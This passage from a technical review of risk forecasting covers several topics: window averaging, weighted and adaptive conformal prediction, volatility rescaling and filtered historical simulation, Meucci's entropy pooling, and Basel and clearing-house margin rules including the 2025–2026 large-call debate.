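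Across the three markets and four years, the average of six windows beat the single window in 11 cases out of 12, losing only in New England in 2024. The average of all 673 windows beat it in every case, but usually by a smaller margin. Most of the 673 are so similar in length to others that they add little, while the six combine three very short windows with three long ones. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* reports a similar result for risk forecasts, where combinations of six methods chosen for their variety were better than combinations of all 90.

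Serafin and Nitka compare the averages only with the longest window, so part of the gain may come from using newer data. Forecasts with smaller errors also didn't always lead to higher profits. In New England in 2023, the average of six windows had an error 10% lower than the single window's, but a simulated battery owner made $218 trading on the average, compared with $295 on the single window.

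These are point forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) extends the idea by using point forecasts from 673 windows to build whole distributions of electricity prices.

When a forecaster combines windows, averaging their scenario weights can give a different result from averaging their forecasts. In the earlier example where volatility doubles, a window of only calm days gives a 1% VaR of 2.33 and a window of only turbulent days gives 4.65, so the average forecast is 3.49. Averaging the weights gives 4.11, the VaR of an equal mix of calm and turbulent days. Averaging the weights is more cautious here, and it keeps all the quantiles consistent with one distribution.

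Averaging over half-lives makes only a small difference. The average of the weights for λ = 0.97 and λ = 0.99 has an effective number of 113 observations. Twenty days after a change, it has 32% of its weight on new data, compared with 30% for a single decay factor with the same effective number. After 100 days, it has less weight on new data than the single decay factor, 79% compared with 83%.

### Intervals from past forecast errors

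Conformal prediction uses the size of any model's past errors to put an interval around its forecast. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and records its absolute errors on other observations. With 99 such errors, the 90% interval extends above and below the new forecast by the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. Drift and structural breaks violate exchangeability.

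Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past error a weight fixed in advance, such as ρ for the newest, ρ² for the one before it, and so on. The upcoming error gets a weight of 1 and is treated as infinite. The forecaster then divides all the weights by their total and takes the weighted quantile of the errors. If the errors are the past losses, this quantile is a VaR, and the method differs from BRW without interpolation mainly in including the infinite loss.

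That extra loss has a weight of about 1 − ρ when the record is long. At ρ = 0.97 the weight is 3%, more than the 1% that a 99% limit leaves above it, so the limit is infinite. Conformal prediction keeps its guarantee by giving an infinite limit when the data cannot support a finite one. The BRW method gives a finite 1% VaR from the same decay factor, but it produces too many exceedances even in an unchanging market.

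When the distribution changes, the loss of coverage is at most

the sum of wᵢ × dᵢ over all past observations,

where wᵢ is the final weight and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of errors changes if observation i swaps places with the new one. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent observations, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of observation i and the new observation.

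Barber and colleagues work out the bound for two kinds of change:

- **Gradual drift.** If the distance grows by at most ε with each step back in time, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ).
- **A break k steps ago.** The loss is at most ρ^k, the share of weight still on data from before the break.

The bound for a break is very loose for tail forecasts. Twenty days after the break, with ρ = 0.99, it allows coverage to fall by 82 percentage points. In the earlier example where volatility doubled, losses exceeded the 1% VaR on 5.2% of days at that point, so coverage was only about four points too low. The bound doesn't fall to one percentage point until 458 days after the break. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an additive bound is a poor fit when the target error rate is tiny.

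Their test on Australian electricity data used intervals meant to cover the amount transferred between two states 90% of the time. Equal weights gave 85.2% coverage, and decaying weights with ρ = 0.99 gave 89.0% with intervals 7% wider. Using the same decay to fit the forecasting model as well gave 89.3%, with intervals 7% narrower than under equal weights. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove the drift, all three versions covered 90% to 91%, and decay made the intervals only 2% to 4% wider than equal weights did.

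### Choosing conformal weights

The coverage bound is not enough to choose ρ, because under drift it always improves with faster decay. Setting all past weights to zero loses no coverage but makes the interval infinitely wide. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of ρ as an open question. Their guarantee also requires fixed weights, so a window picked by the bootstrap test would need a more complicated version of it.

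Recent work tries to measure the effect of noise as well as staleness. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) combines a similar bound with a term that grows as the weights become more concentrated. It is meant for choosing between forecasting models, but the trade-off is the same. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) mixes equal weights, extra weight on the most recent data and exponential decay, and sets the proportions and decay rate by cross-validation. For steady drift, *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) derives the same match between window and decay, N = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), and proves that weights that fall linearly to zero do at least as well as either when tuned.

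Most conformal forecasters still seem to set the decay by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls a fixed exponential decay the most common choice. It also describes learning the weights from the content of the data, because a heatwave may resemble a heatwave from two years ago more than it resembles the weather of two days ago.

### Moving the level after each hit or miss

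Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, leave the weights alone and change which quantile the forecaster reads. If α is the target error rate and α_t the rate used on day t, then

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t and so widens the next interval. With a 10% target and their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the intervals less stable. Their theory puts the best γ in proportion to the square root of the daily change in the ideal α_t, which nobody observes.

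They tried the rule on the squared daily returns of 12 stocks, using a GARCH model refitted to the latest 1,250 days. With a fixed error rate of 10%, coverage over two-year periods sometimes moved far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive rule, it stayed within the range that chance would produce. They plot four stocks for which the fixed rate clearly failed, but report that the adaptive rule worked well for all 12.

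The long-run guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. Over T days, the share of misses differs from α by at most (m + γ)/(γT), where m is the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁. After ten years of daily data with γ = 0.005, the bound is about seven percentage points for a 90% interval and about eight for a 1% VaR, where it is too loose to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate, so intervals that are too narrow in a crisis and too wide afterwards can satisfy it.

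A step size that works for a 90% interval is much too large for a 1% VaR. With γ = 0.005, one exceedance cuts the level from 1% to about 0.5%, and a second cuts it almost to zero. A third makes it negative, and the VaR becomes infinite. Each day without an exceedance raises the level by only 0.005 percentage points, so the VaR would stay infinite for 97 trading days. Cutting γ to 0.0005 avoids this, but it takes about ten exceedances in quick succession to bring the level down from 1% to 0.5%.

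## Adjusting the observations or matching current conditions

Weights, windows and adaptive error rates all leave past returns unchanged. If the market has just become twice as volatile, every recorded loss may be too small, and changing the probabilities assigned to those losses cannot make them larger. One remedy is to rescale past returns to today's volatility. Another is to favour past periods when the market resembled today's, however long ago they were.

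### Rescaling returns to current volatility

Hull and White, in *Incorporating volatility updating into the historical simulation method for value-at-risk* (1998), adjust each past return for the difference between volatility then and now:

rescaled return = past return × (current volatility / volatility at the time).

A 2% loss on a day when volatility was 1% was a move of two standard deviations. If volatility is now 2%, the equivalent loss is 4%. The forecaster rescales every return this way and then runs historical simulation as usual. The table applies the formula to four invented losses.

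| Actual loss | Volatility at the time | Loss in standard deviations | Rescaled loss, volatility now 2% | Rescaled loss, volatility now 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.5 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 6.0% | 12.0% |

The smallest loss becomes the largest because it happened in a very calm market. With volatility at 4%, it becomes a 12% loss, twice the worst loss on record.

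If the volatility estimates use exponential weights, the forecaster still has to choose a half-life. Each day's variance estimate is λ times the previous estimate plus (1 − λ) times the latest squared return, and the decay factor λ sets the half-life. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy put the usual value of λ between 0.94 and 0.99.

A short half-life causes less error here than in the BRW method. With λ = 0.94 and normal returns, the volatility estimate has a standard error of about 12%. Estimating the 1% quantile from 1,000 rescaled returns raises the total standard error to only about 13%, compared with 28% for the BRW method.

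Rescaling can also be combined with recency weights, using one half-life for the volatility estimate and another for the scenario probabilities. Rebonato's *Combining non-constant weights with historical simulation VaR* extends Hull and White's method to unequally weighted observations and finds the combination particularly useful for seasonal data. For other data, the weights may add little. Cipollini and colleagues found no benefit from recency weights after dividing returns by forecast volatility.

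### Gains, losses and implausible crashes

Unlike the BRW method, rescaling raises VaR after a large gain, because the variance formula squares each return. Suppose volatility is 1%, λ is 0.94 and a portfolio gains 5% in a day. The new variance is 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5² = 2.44, so volatility rises to 1.56%. Every past loss in the simulation grows by 56%, and so does VaR. With rescaling, the investor who had shorted shares in October 1987 would have had a higher VaR on the morning after the crash.

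The same arithmetic can produce absurd scenarios. If the market falls 20% when volatility is 1%, the volatility estimate jumps to 5%. The crash was a move of 20 standard deviations, so rescaling it to the new volatility gives a loss of 100%. Logarithmic returns would limit the loss to 63%, which is still hard to believe for a broad share index. Rescaling assumes that if a shock can hit a calm market, one five times as large can hit a turbulent market the next day.

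### Simulating several days ahead

Barone-Adesi, Bourgoin and Giannopoulos (1998), in *Don't look back*, modified historical simulation to allow for both fat tails and changing volatility. In 1999 Barone-Adesi and Giannopoulos, with Vosper, presented a version called filtered historical simulation. At a horizon of one period, Pritsker notes, it is the same as Hull and White's method. Over ten days it also lets volatility change along the way:

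1. Fit a volatility model, such as GARCH, and divide each past return by the volatility the model gives for that day. The results are standardised returns.
2. Draw one standardised return at random and multiply it by the volatility forecast for tomorrow.
3. Put this simulated return into the model to get volatility for the following day.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path covers ten days, then simulate thousands of such paths and read VaR from their total returns.

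To forecast several assets together, the forecaster draws a past date and uses every asset's standardised return from that date. This preserves the relationships between the assets without estimating their correlations separately.

Large moves make further large moves more likely in the simulation, as they do in markets. In Pritsker's model of the pound, for example, long-run volatility is 0.69% a day. A first draw of −3 gives a loss of 2.1% and raises the next day's volatility to 0.89%. A second draw of −3 then gives a loss of 2.7%.

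### How well rescaling performs

Hull and White tested their method on nine years of daily data for 12 exchange rates and five stock indices, about 38,000 daily returns in total. That is nearly seven times the number of test days in the original BRW study, though many of the series would have moved together. They reported a substantial improvement over the more common forms of historical simulation, including the BRW method.

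Rescaling was also the most accurate method in Gomes's thesis. *The Historical Simulation Method for Value-at-Risk*, a review of published tests, ranks filtered historical simulation best on conditional coverage, which requires the right exceedance rate at all times, not just on average. The review finds GARCH models hardly better than plain historical simulation by the same standard.

Gurrola-Perez and Murphy's simulations of crude oil and gasoil futures show what rescaling can and cannot correct. The simulated position is a spread, so its value depends on the gap between the two prices. The table gives the average number of days in 1,000 on which the loss exceeds the 1% VaR. This number should be about ten.

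| Simulated change | No rescaling | Rescaled, λ = 0.97 | Rescaled, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Volatility 50% higher for 200 days | 13.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Correlation halves midway | 17.6 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

Rescaling handles a rise in volatility well but hardly helps when the correlation changes. The benefit was less clear on real data. For a low-risk mix of three energy futures, rescaling with λ = 0.97 led to 12 exceedances in 1,000 days, compared with 9 without it. For a spread between two types of crude oil, the rescaled VaR failed all three coverage tests.

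### Dependence on the volatility model

Rescaling works only if the standardised returns keep the same distribution over time, which means the ratio of the 1% quantile to volatility must stay constant. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out that the centre of the distribution largely determines volatility, so the tail can lengthen without a matching change in the volatility estimate.

They also found that rescaling can make tails fatter. They measured kurtosis, which is high when extreme values are common, in 500 returns on each of three energy contracts. Rescaling raised kurtosis from 3.6 to 7.4 for crude oil, from 1.0 to 3.0 for gasoil and from 1.3 to 2.7 for natural gas, even though dividing by changing volatility should lower it. A likely reason is that some large moves came when estimated volatility was low, and rescaling enlarged them further.

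Gurrola-Perez and Murphy also tested rescaling on simulated normal returns, for which the 1% VaR should be 2.33 times the standard deviation. The rescaled VaR was too low on average, by more than sampling error could explain. They take this as a warning that standardised returns may not have a stable distribution.

A timing error could have the same effect. If the volatility used to standardise a day's return includes that return, a large loss raises the volatility it is divided by. With λ = 0.97, this alone would lower the ratio from 2.33 to about 2.2. The forecaster should therefore divide each return by the volatility forecast made the day before.

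A simpler version avoids some of these distortions by multiplying all past returns by one factor, current volatility divided by average volatility over the window. The factor changes the size of the returns but not the shape of their distribution or their correlations. In the simulation with constant volatility and correlation, this version had 8.8 exceedances with λ = 0.97, so it was slightly too cautious. It cannot correct for differences in volatility between past days.

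### Changing correlations

Rescaling each asset separately also does not update old correlations. If the correlation between two equally volatile assets falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the volatility of the spread between them rises by 73%, although neither asset has become more volatile. The rescaled past scenarios still reflect the higher correlation.

To test whether correlations stay constant, Pritsker fitted volatility models to ten currencies from 1973 to mid-1986 and compared the standardised returns in the two halves of the period. He rejected a constant correlation in 86 of 90 cases, though ten currencies form only 45 pairs, so he appears to have counted each pair twice. Many correlations also changed significantly from one year to the next. He warns that drawing scenarios from the wrong period can make a risky position look hedged or a hedged one look risky.

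One solution is to rescale past returns to match today's whole covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances. The forecaster first transforms the returns so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then applies today's matrix to them. In Gurrola-Perez and Murphy's simulations, this cut the exceedances after the fall in correlation to about 11. With exponential weights, however, all the variances and covariances must have the same half-life, and a short half-life makes the correlations unstable.

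A bank can instead calculate what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each past day and rescale those totals. A change in correlation then shows up in the portfolio's volatility, but the bank can no longer see which market has become riskier.

### How much history rescaling needs

Rescaling makes old returns more comparable with new ones, so a forecaster can use a longer record, which filtered historical simulation may need. Pritsker tested the method on simulated currencies, using the correct volatility model and parameters. Even so, with two years of daily data, the method understated the ten-day 1% VaR about two-thirds of the time, by an average of 10%, and overstated it 28% of the time, by an average of 9%.

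Simulating more paths would not have solved the problem, because the simulation cannot produce a standardised return outside the range of the about 500 observed in two years. A new return has roughly a 0.4% chance of falling outside that range, so the chance that at least one does over ten days is about 4%. Such a shock also raises volatility for the rest of the path, so the simulation omits the paths that matter most for a 1% VaR.

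A longer record contains more extreme shocks but also more outdated correlations. Pritsker was reluctant to shorten the record to keep the correlations current, because that would discard information about the tails. His results are preliminary and cover only two sets of starting volatilities. He also notes that Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper found the opposite error on real portfolios containing interest-rate swaps, where their method overstated risk at long horizons.

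### Choosing past periods that resemble today

Rescaling changes the size of past moves, but today's market may differ from last year's in other ways. When inflation is high, for instance, bonds and shares may fall together more often. A forecaster can then give more weight to past periods with similar inflation, even if they were many years ago.

The simplest method uses an indicator, called a state variable. It gives equal probability to every past period in which the variable was close to its current value, and zero to all others. As in a rolling window, the weights drop abruptly to zero, but here they don't depend on recency.

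Meucci combines similarity with recency. As Sebastian and Gebbie set out his method, the forecaster:

1. Gives each past period an exponentially decaying probability qᵢ.
2. Finds the periods in which the state variable z was close to today's value, and calculates its mean and standard deviation over them.
3. Looks for new probabilities pᵢ that give z the same mean over the whole record, and a standard deviation no larger.
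4. Chooses, among all the probabilities that meet these conditions, those closest to the starting ones.

Closeness here means the lowest relative entropy, which is

the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all observations.

Relative entropy is zero if the probabilities have not changed and grows as they move away from the starting ones. At the minimum, ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) must equal a constant plus multiples of the quantities that the conditions restrict, here z and z². The new probabilities are therefore proportional to

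qᵢ × e^(θ₁zᵢ + θ₂zᵢ²),

where a computer finds the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that satisfy the conditions. The recency weight remains as a factor, so if two periods have the same z, the newer one still gets more probability.

This technique, called entropy pooling, can also use weights that aren't exponential and more than one indicator. Ardia and Meucci (2015) explain that the starting distribution can have any shape. In *Time- and State-Dependent Resampling*, Vorobets combines exponential decay with three market states, based on whether the volatility implied by option prices is low, medium or high.

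### A five-month example

Suppose the record has only five months, and λ = 0.8 per month. Each month has a turbulence score from 1 (calm) to 5, measured at its start. The score has just risen to 4, and the forecaster counts scores of 3, 4 and 5 as similar. The three months with those scores have a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.82.

| Age in months | Score | Recency weight | Matching the mean only | Matching the mean and limiting the spread |
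|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 29.7% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% | 4.3% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 19.0% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 15.2% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Effective number of scenarios | | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The last row uses Meucci's entropy formula. Matching only the mean puts half the probability on the most turbulent month, because its score of 5 has to offset the recent low scores. Limiting the spread moves probability towards the month whose score is exactly 4. The two newest months start with more than half of the probability and end with 3%, and the effective number of scenarios falls by a third.

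The loss can be larger in a realistic record. For daily returns with λ = 0.99, the effective number of observations is 199 by the sum-of-squares formula. If the market has just become turbulent and the only earlier turbulent days are the 50 that are 150 to 199 days old, those days together have 8.7% of the weight. If the forecaster wants them to have 80%, the smallest change to the weights multiplies each of theirs by about nine and divides the others by nearly five, which reduces the effective number to 75.

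Each of the 50 days now has more than 1% of the probability, so without interpolation the 1% VaR is at least the worst loss of that one spell. The quality of this forecast depends on how closely the new turbulence resembles the old.

Like recency weighting, entropy pooling cannot create a loss larger than those on record. skfolio's *Entropy Pooling* documentation gives the example of an asset that has never returned less than −10%. No set of probabilities can give it an expected shortfall of 15%, so the user would first have to add artificial scenarios, and the forecast would be only as reliable as those scenarios. Rescaling avoids this limit when the danger comes from higher volatility.

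### A test on South African markets

Sebastian and Gebbie used Meucci's method to divide money among bonds, the dollar–rand exchange rate, and shares in resource, industrial and financial companies, using monthly data from February 1998 to December 2017. They calculated a separate set of probabilities for each of ten state variables, including inflation, economic growth and an index of expected volatility in American shares. They averaged the ten sets, giving more weight to those that spread their probability widely and differed from the rest.

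The forecast returns, volatilities and correlations came from the average probabilities. Every six months, the model chose the portfolio with the highest forecast Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. One benchmark used the same method but weighted all past months equally. The other split the money equally among the five assets. The test began in March 2003, after five years of data.

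| Portfolio | Annual return | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meucci's method | 11.2% | 12.1% | 0.32 | 21% |
| Equal weights on past months | 8.3% | 6.3% | 0.16 | 11% |
| Equal split among assets | 8.1% | 10.9% | 0.08 | 35% |

Meucci's method had the highest return and Sharpe ratio, even after trading costs of 0.5%, but its advantage was not statistically significant. Sebastian and Gebbie had just under 15 years of results. They calculate that it would take 117 years to show at the 95% confidence level that the method beat the benchmark with equally weighted months, and 52 years to show that it beat the equal split.

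The comparison also favored the method somewhat, because Sebastian and Gebbie chose between two versions of it by their Sharpe ratios over the same test period. The version they rejected, a simple average of the ten sets of probabilities, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.16, equal to that of the better benchmark.

They then examined 2,304 combinations of settings. The combination that did best on one part of the data had only about a 1.5% chance of falling below the median on the rest, so the choice of settings does not seem to be badly overfitted. However, this calculation only compares the settings with one another. The strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09, below the 0.11 expected from luck alone given the number of trials.

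Results also changed with the length of the initial training window. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Initial training window | Test begins | Meucci's method | Equal weights on past months | Equal split among assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | March 2003 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 8 years | March 2006 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 10 years | March 2008 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| 12 years | March 2010 | 0.14 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

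With a 12-year initial training window, Meucci's method did worse than the benchmark with equally weighted months. The training window grows every month, so a longer initial window mainly makes the test start later. The equal split needs no training, yet its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.08 to −0.18 when the test began three years later. Much of the variation therefore comes from the choice of test period, and the strong result in the main test depends heavily on 2003–2006.

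Sebastian and Gebbie's algorithm also relied on little data. It treats about a tenth of past months as similar to the present, which was only six months at the start of the test. The starting probabilities had a half-life of five years, so they were nearly equal in the first five-year sample, with an effective number of observations of 58 out of 60. Neither benchmark used exponential decay alone, so it is unclear whether matching market conditions improved on ordinary recency weighting.

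## Regulatory limits and the cost of fast response

When a risk forecast determines how much capital or cash a firm must provide, a fast response has a cost that quantile loss and exceedance counts do not measure. A bank whose VaR doubles in a week may have to raise capital or sell holdings while prices are falling. A fund that trades futures may have to post extra cash the next morning.

The fund's payment goes to a clearing house, or central counterparty, which stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and guarantees both sides. Funds usually trade through a clearing member, often a bank, which passes the clearing house's demands for payment on to them. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. Initial margin covers what the clearing house could lose while closing out the positions of a member that defaults. That loss has to be forecast, so the initial margin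 depends on the window length or half-life used.

Between the end of February and mid-March 2020, as COVID-19 hit the markets, the initial margin required by clearing houses rose by about $300 billion, or 40%. The figure comes from BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), a joint report by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the international bodies for payment systems and securities regulators. Margin rose by 62% at clearing houses for exchange-traded derivatives, but by about 20% at those for interest-rate swaps and currencies. Part of the increase came from changes in trading activity rather than from the models. Margin also had further to rise where models had set it low in calm markets.

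### Procyclicality and one way to measure it

Risk management is procyclical if it changes in step with market, business or credit cycles in a way that may cause or worsen financial instability. Higher margin requirements can force investors to sell, and the sales can make prices more volatile, which raises the requirements again. Some increase is intended, because a clearing house needs more protection when markets become riskier.

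A measure called the large call gives the biggest percentage rise in margin over a short period. CPMI-IOSCO's *Public quantitative disclosure standards for central counterparties* (2015), in a draft revision of May 2026, defines it as the largest value of

(m_b − m_a) / m_a,

where m_a and m_b are the margins on two days in the observation period, and day b is at most n business days after day a. Clearing houses would publish it for n = 1 and n = 20, over the past three months and the past year. If the margin on a contract is $100, $104, $130, $125 and $156 on successive days, the one-day large call is 25% and the 20-day large call is 56%.

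The next table applies the measure to the earlier example in which volatility suddenly doubles. The calculation sets margin equal to the 1% VaR and, as before, ignores sampling noise, which would make real jumps more abrupt.

| Weights | One-day large call | 20-day large call | Chance of a loss above margin after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.94 | 12% | 89% | 1.4% |
| λ = 0.992 | 1.5% | 33% | 6.2% |
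| 250-day window | 0.8% | 17% | 8.7% |

The scheme that responds fastest protects the clearing house best but requires members to post the most cash. No choice of λ avoids this conflict. For margin to rise less in a crisis without leaving the clearing house exposed, it must already be higher before the crisis.

The draft pairs each large margin call with the largest rise in volatility at around the same time, so that readers can see whether margin rose for a good reason. It measures volatility as the standard deviation of daily returns over three months, an equally weighted rolling window. In the example, this measure would have risen by only about 40% after 20 days, so margin based on λ = 0.94 would look like an overreaction even though it would still be 6% too low.

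### The older Basel rule on the age of data

The Basel Committee's older, VaR-based capital rules limit fast decay. As the rule is usually quoted, a bank needs at least one year of data, and if it weights the data unequally, the weighted average age of the observations must be at least six months. National versions can differ, so the requirements for a bank that still uses the VaR rules may depend on its country.

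With a long record, the mean age of observations under exponential decay is λ/(1 − λ). For the mean age to be at least six months, or about 125 trading days, λ has to be at least 125/126 (about 0.992), which corresponds to a half-life of about 87 days. The RiskMetrics value of 0.94 is far too low, with a mean age of 16 days. Even 0.99 is too low, with a mean age of 99 days, as are all the decay factors that Boudoukh and colleagues used.

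Exponential weights with a half-life of 87 days give the data the same average age as an equally weighted 250-day window, so the rule lets a bank change the shape of the weights but not make the data fresher on average. The limit is stricter when the record is short. With 250 days of data, equal weights have a mean age of almost exactly six months, so any noticeable decay would break the rule. With 500 days, λ must be at least 0.993, a half-life of about 97 days.

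### The current expected-shortfall standard

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, replaces VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall for setting market-risk capital. Its rules on observation periods set the periods directly, with no test of the observations' average age. A bank must search data going back to at least 2007 for the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have lost most, and must weight observations within those 12 months equally.

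Many of today's risk factors, such as the price of a recently issued bond, have no data from 2008. The bank therefore calculates the stressed ES from a reduced set of factors with long histories and scales it up:

ES = stressed ES (reduced set) × current ES (all factors) / current ES (reduced set).

The ratio cannot be less than 1, and "current" means the latest 12 months. Suppose the stressed figure is $50 million and the two current figures are $24 million and $20 million. The result is $50 million × 24/20, or $60 million. If volatility then doubles for every factor, the current figures rise to $48 million and $40 million as the new data come in, but the result is still $60 million because their ratio hasn't changed.

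The half-life used to weight the current data therefore has little effect on this figure, because a general rise in volatility cancels out of the ratio. Capital rises if the new turmoil becomes the worst 12 months on record for the portfolio, or if it affects the missing factors more than the others. Banks must update the stress period at least quarterly, and sooner if the portfolio's risk factors change materially. This approach keeps capital stable, but it requires banks to hold crisis-level capital in calm years.

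The sentence requiring equal weights covers only the stress period, so a literal reading of the standard leaves open whether a bank may use decaying weights within the current 12 months. Supervisors may also require a shorter current period after a sharp rise in volatility, but not one under six months. An equally weighted six-month window has a mean age of about three months, half the minimum mean age under the older rule.

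Adoption of the new market-risk requirements has been slow. The EU has postponed them to 1 January 2027 (A&O Shearman, *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk*, 2025). In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary relief for EU banks because it expected some other major jurisdictions to start even later (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements*, 2026).

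### Lookback rules for clearing houses

EU rules require clearing houses to base initial margin on at least the latest 12 months of data and to include periods of stress. Article 28 of Delegated Regulation 153/2013 also tells them to avoid big steps in margin where possible, provided that this does not weaken the clearing house. The text on Better Regulation, a legal information service, requires at least one of three options:

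- Add a buffer of at least 25% to the calculated margin, and let it run down temporarily when calculated margin rises sharply. If the calculated figure goes from $100 to $140, members who were already paying $125 face an increase of 12% instead of 40%.
- Give stressed observations at least 25% of the weight in the lookback period.
- Keep margin at or above the level implied by volatility over the past ten years.

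The second option is a form of scenario weighting. Suppose returns are normal and the stressed scenarios are twice as volatile as the calm ones. Giving the stressed scenarios 25% of the weight raises the 1% VaR by 51% in calm markets. If volatility then doubles, margin has to rise by 32% to reach the correct level, compared with 100% without the weighting. If a clearing house instead averaged the calm and stressed margins, with 25% of the weight on the stressed one, it would charge 25% more in calm markets but need a 60% increase when volatility doubled.

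The third option sets a floor calculated from a long history. In the first section's example of calm and turbulent spells, long-run volatility is 1%, so the floor for a normal 1% VaR is 2.33%. This is twice the correct figure for calm days. When turbulence arrives and the correct figure rises to 4.65%, margin doubles instead of quadrupling.

In July 2023 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposed more uniform procedures for choosing and reviewing these tools, partly to soften the effect of big steps on members and their clients (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA final report on the review of the RTS*, 2023). The options were still in the regulation in December 2024, but it is unclear whether the Commission has amended them since. The Bank of England has published near-final rules for clearing houses that ease its earlier plans on capital and margin. The final version is due in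 2027, and clearing houses must comply by 1 April 2028 (Wraight, *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans*, 2026).

### The 2025 margin report and the 2026 consultation

The January 2025 BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO report makes ten proposals, eight for clearing houses and two for their members. It sets no maximum half-life, minimum lookback or cap on margin increases. The working group behind it wanted baseline expectations that clearing houses could adapt to their markets. About 40% of the clearing houses the group surveyed already had an internal limit on procyclicality, usually a maximum rise in margin over a number of days.

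Three of the proposals bear most directly on fast response. Clearing houses should publish a standard measure of responsiveness, which became the large call. They should also have an internal framework for judging responsiveness together with coverage and cost, and explain the model settings, such as the lookback period, that affect how far and how fast margin rises in a crisis.

BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO (2025) summarises the responses to the 2024 draft and notes that respondents were less keen on proposals that placed new requirements on their own sector. Clearing members and clients strongly supported tools for simulating future margin calls. Clearing houses objected to the cost of simulating hypothetical stress and warned that users might rely on the results too much. Some public authorities also worried that the tools could create a false sense of security. All respondents who ranked coverage,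 cost and responsiveness put coverage first.

In May 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) opened a consultation on adding the eight proposals for clearing houses to existing guidance and disclosure standards. CPMI-IOSCO describes the changes as clarifying acceptable ways to follow existing principles, not as new standards. Comments closed on 30 June, and the text was apparently still a draft in early December. Clearing houses would have 12 months after the final version to start the new disclosures.

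The sharpest disagreement is over the large call. CCP Global's *CPMI-IOSCO Consultation on Updated Guidance and Public Disclosures* (2026), the response from the clearing houses' association, reports that some of its members want to drop the measure and the internal framework as drafted. They argue that a figure for a single product is misleading because their models set margin for whole portfolios, in which positions can offset each other. They also argue that a figure calculated in a calm market could lead clearing members to underestimate the cash they will need in a volatile one.

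ISDA, the derivatives trade association, makes the same point about calm markets on behalf of its buy-side and sell-side members, but supports the measure. It wants clearing houses to report the measure for past crises as well because, it argues, figures from a one-year observation period will be of little use until after the next crisis. ISDA acknowledges that many clearing houses disagree with its response. FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association, also proposes a fixed list of episodes, including 2007–2009, early 2020 and the British government bond crisis of 2022, with six to twelve months of data on either side of each.

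ISDA and FIA have the stronger case on this point. A one-year observation period has the same defect as a rolling window, since a crisis disappears from the figures after a year. The working group chose short periods partly because old episodes could obscure new ones, but publishing crisis figures separately would avoid that. Ideally, clearing houses would run their current models on the old data, because the margin they actually charged in 2020 may reflect a model they have since replaced. The objection about portfolios still stands, since a member cannot work out from the figure for a single product how much its own margin will rise.

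Simulators could fill that gap, but ISDA warns against testing a crisis as one large jump. In many VaR models, margin depends on the path prices take. A crisis that unfolds over several weeks adds bad scenarios each day and keeps changing the volatility estimate used for rescaling. ISDA says replaying the actual daily moves can raise margin two to three times as much as a one-step scenario does.

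Both trade associations object that the draft asks clearing houses only to consider offering simulators, whereas the 2025 report said they should make them available. CCP Global also objects that the consultation leaves out the two proposals for clearing members, who often set their clients' margin and are better placed to explain it. The EU is preparing more binding rules. ESMA's *Final Report on the Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026) sets out what clearing houses and the firms that provide clearing to clients would have to disclose about their models and simulations.

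The argument over how quickly margin should respond has continued with clearing houses' newer VaR-based models. In *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (June 2026), Clancy reported that banks found these models less prone to sudden jumps in margin, but also less predictable and more likely to set margin too low.
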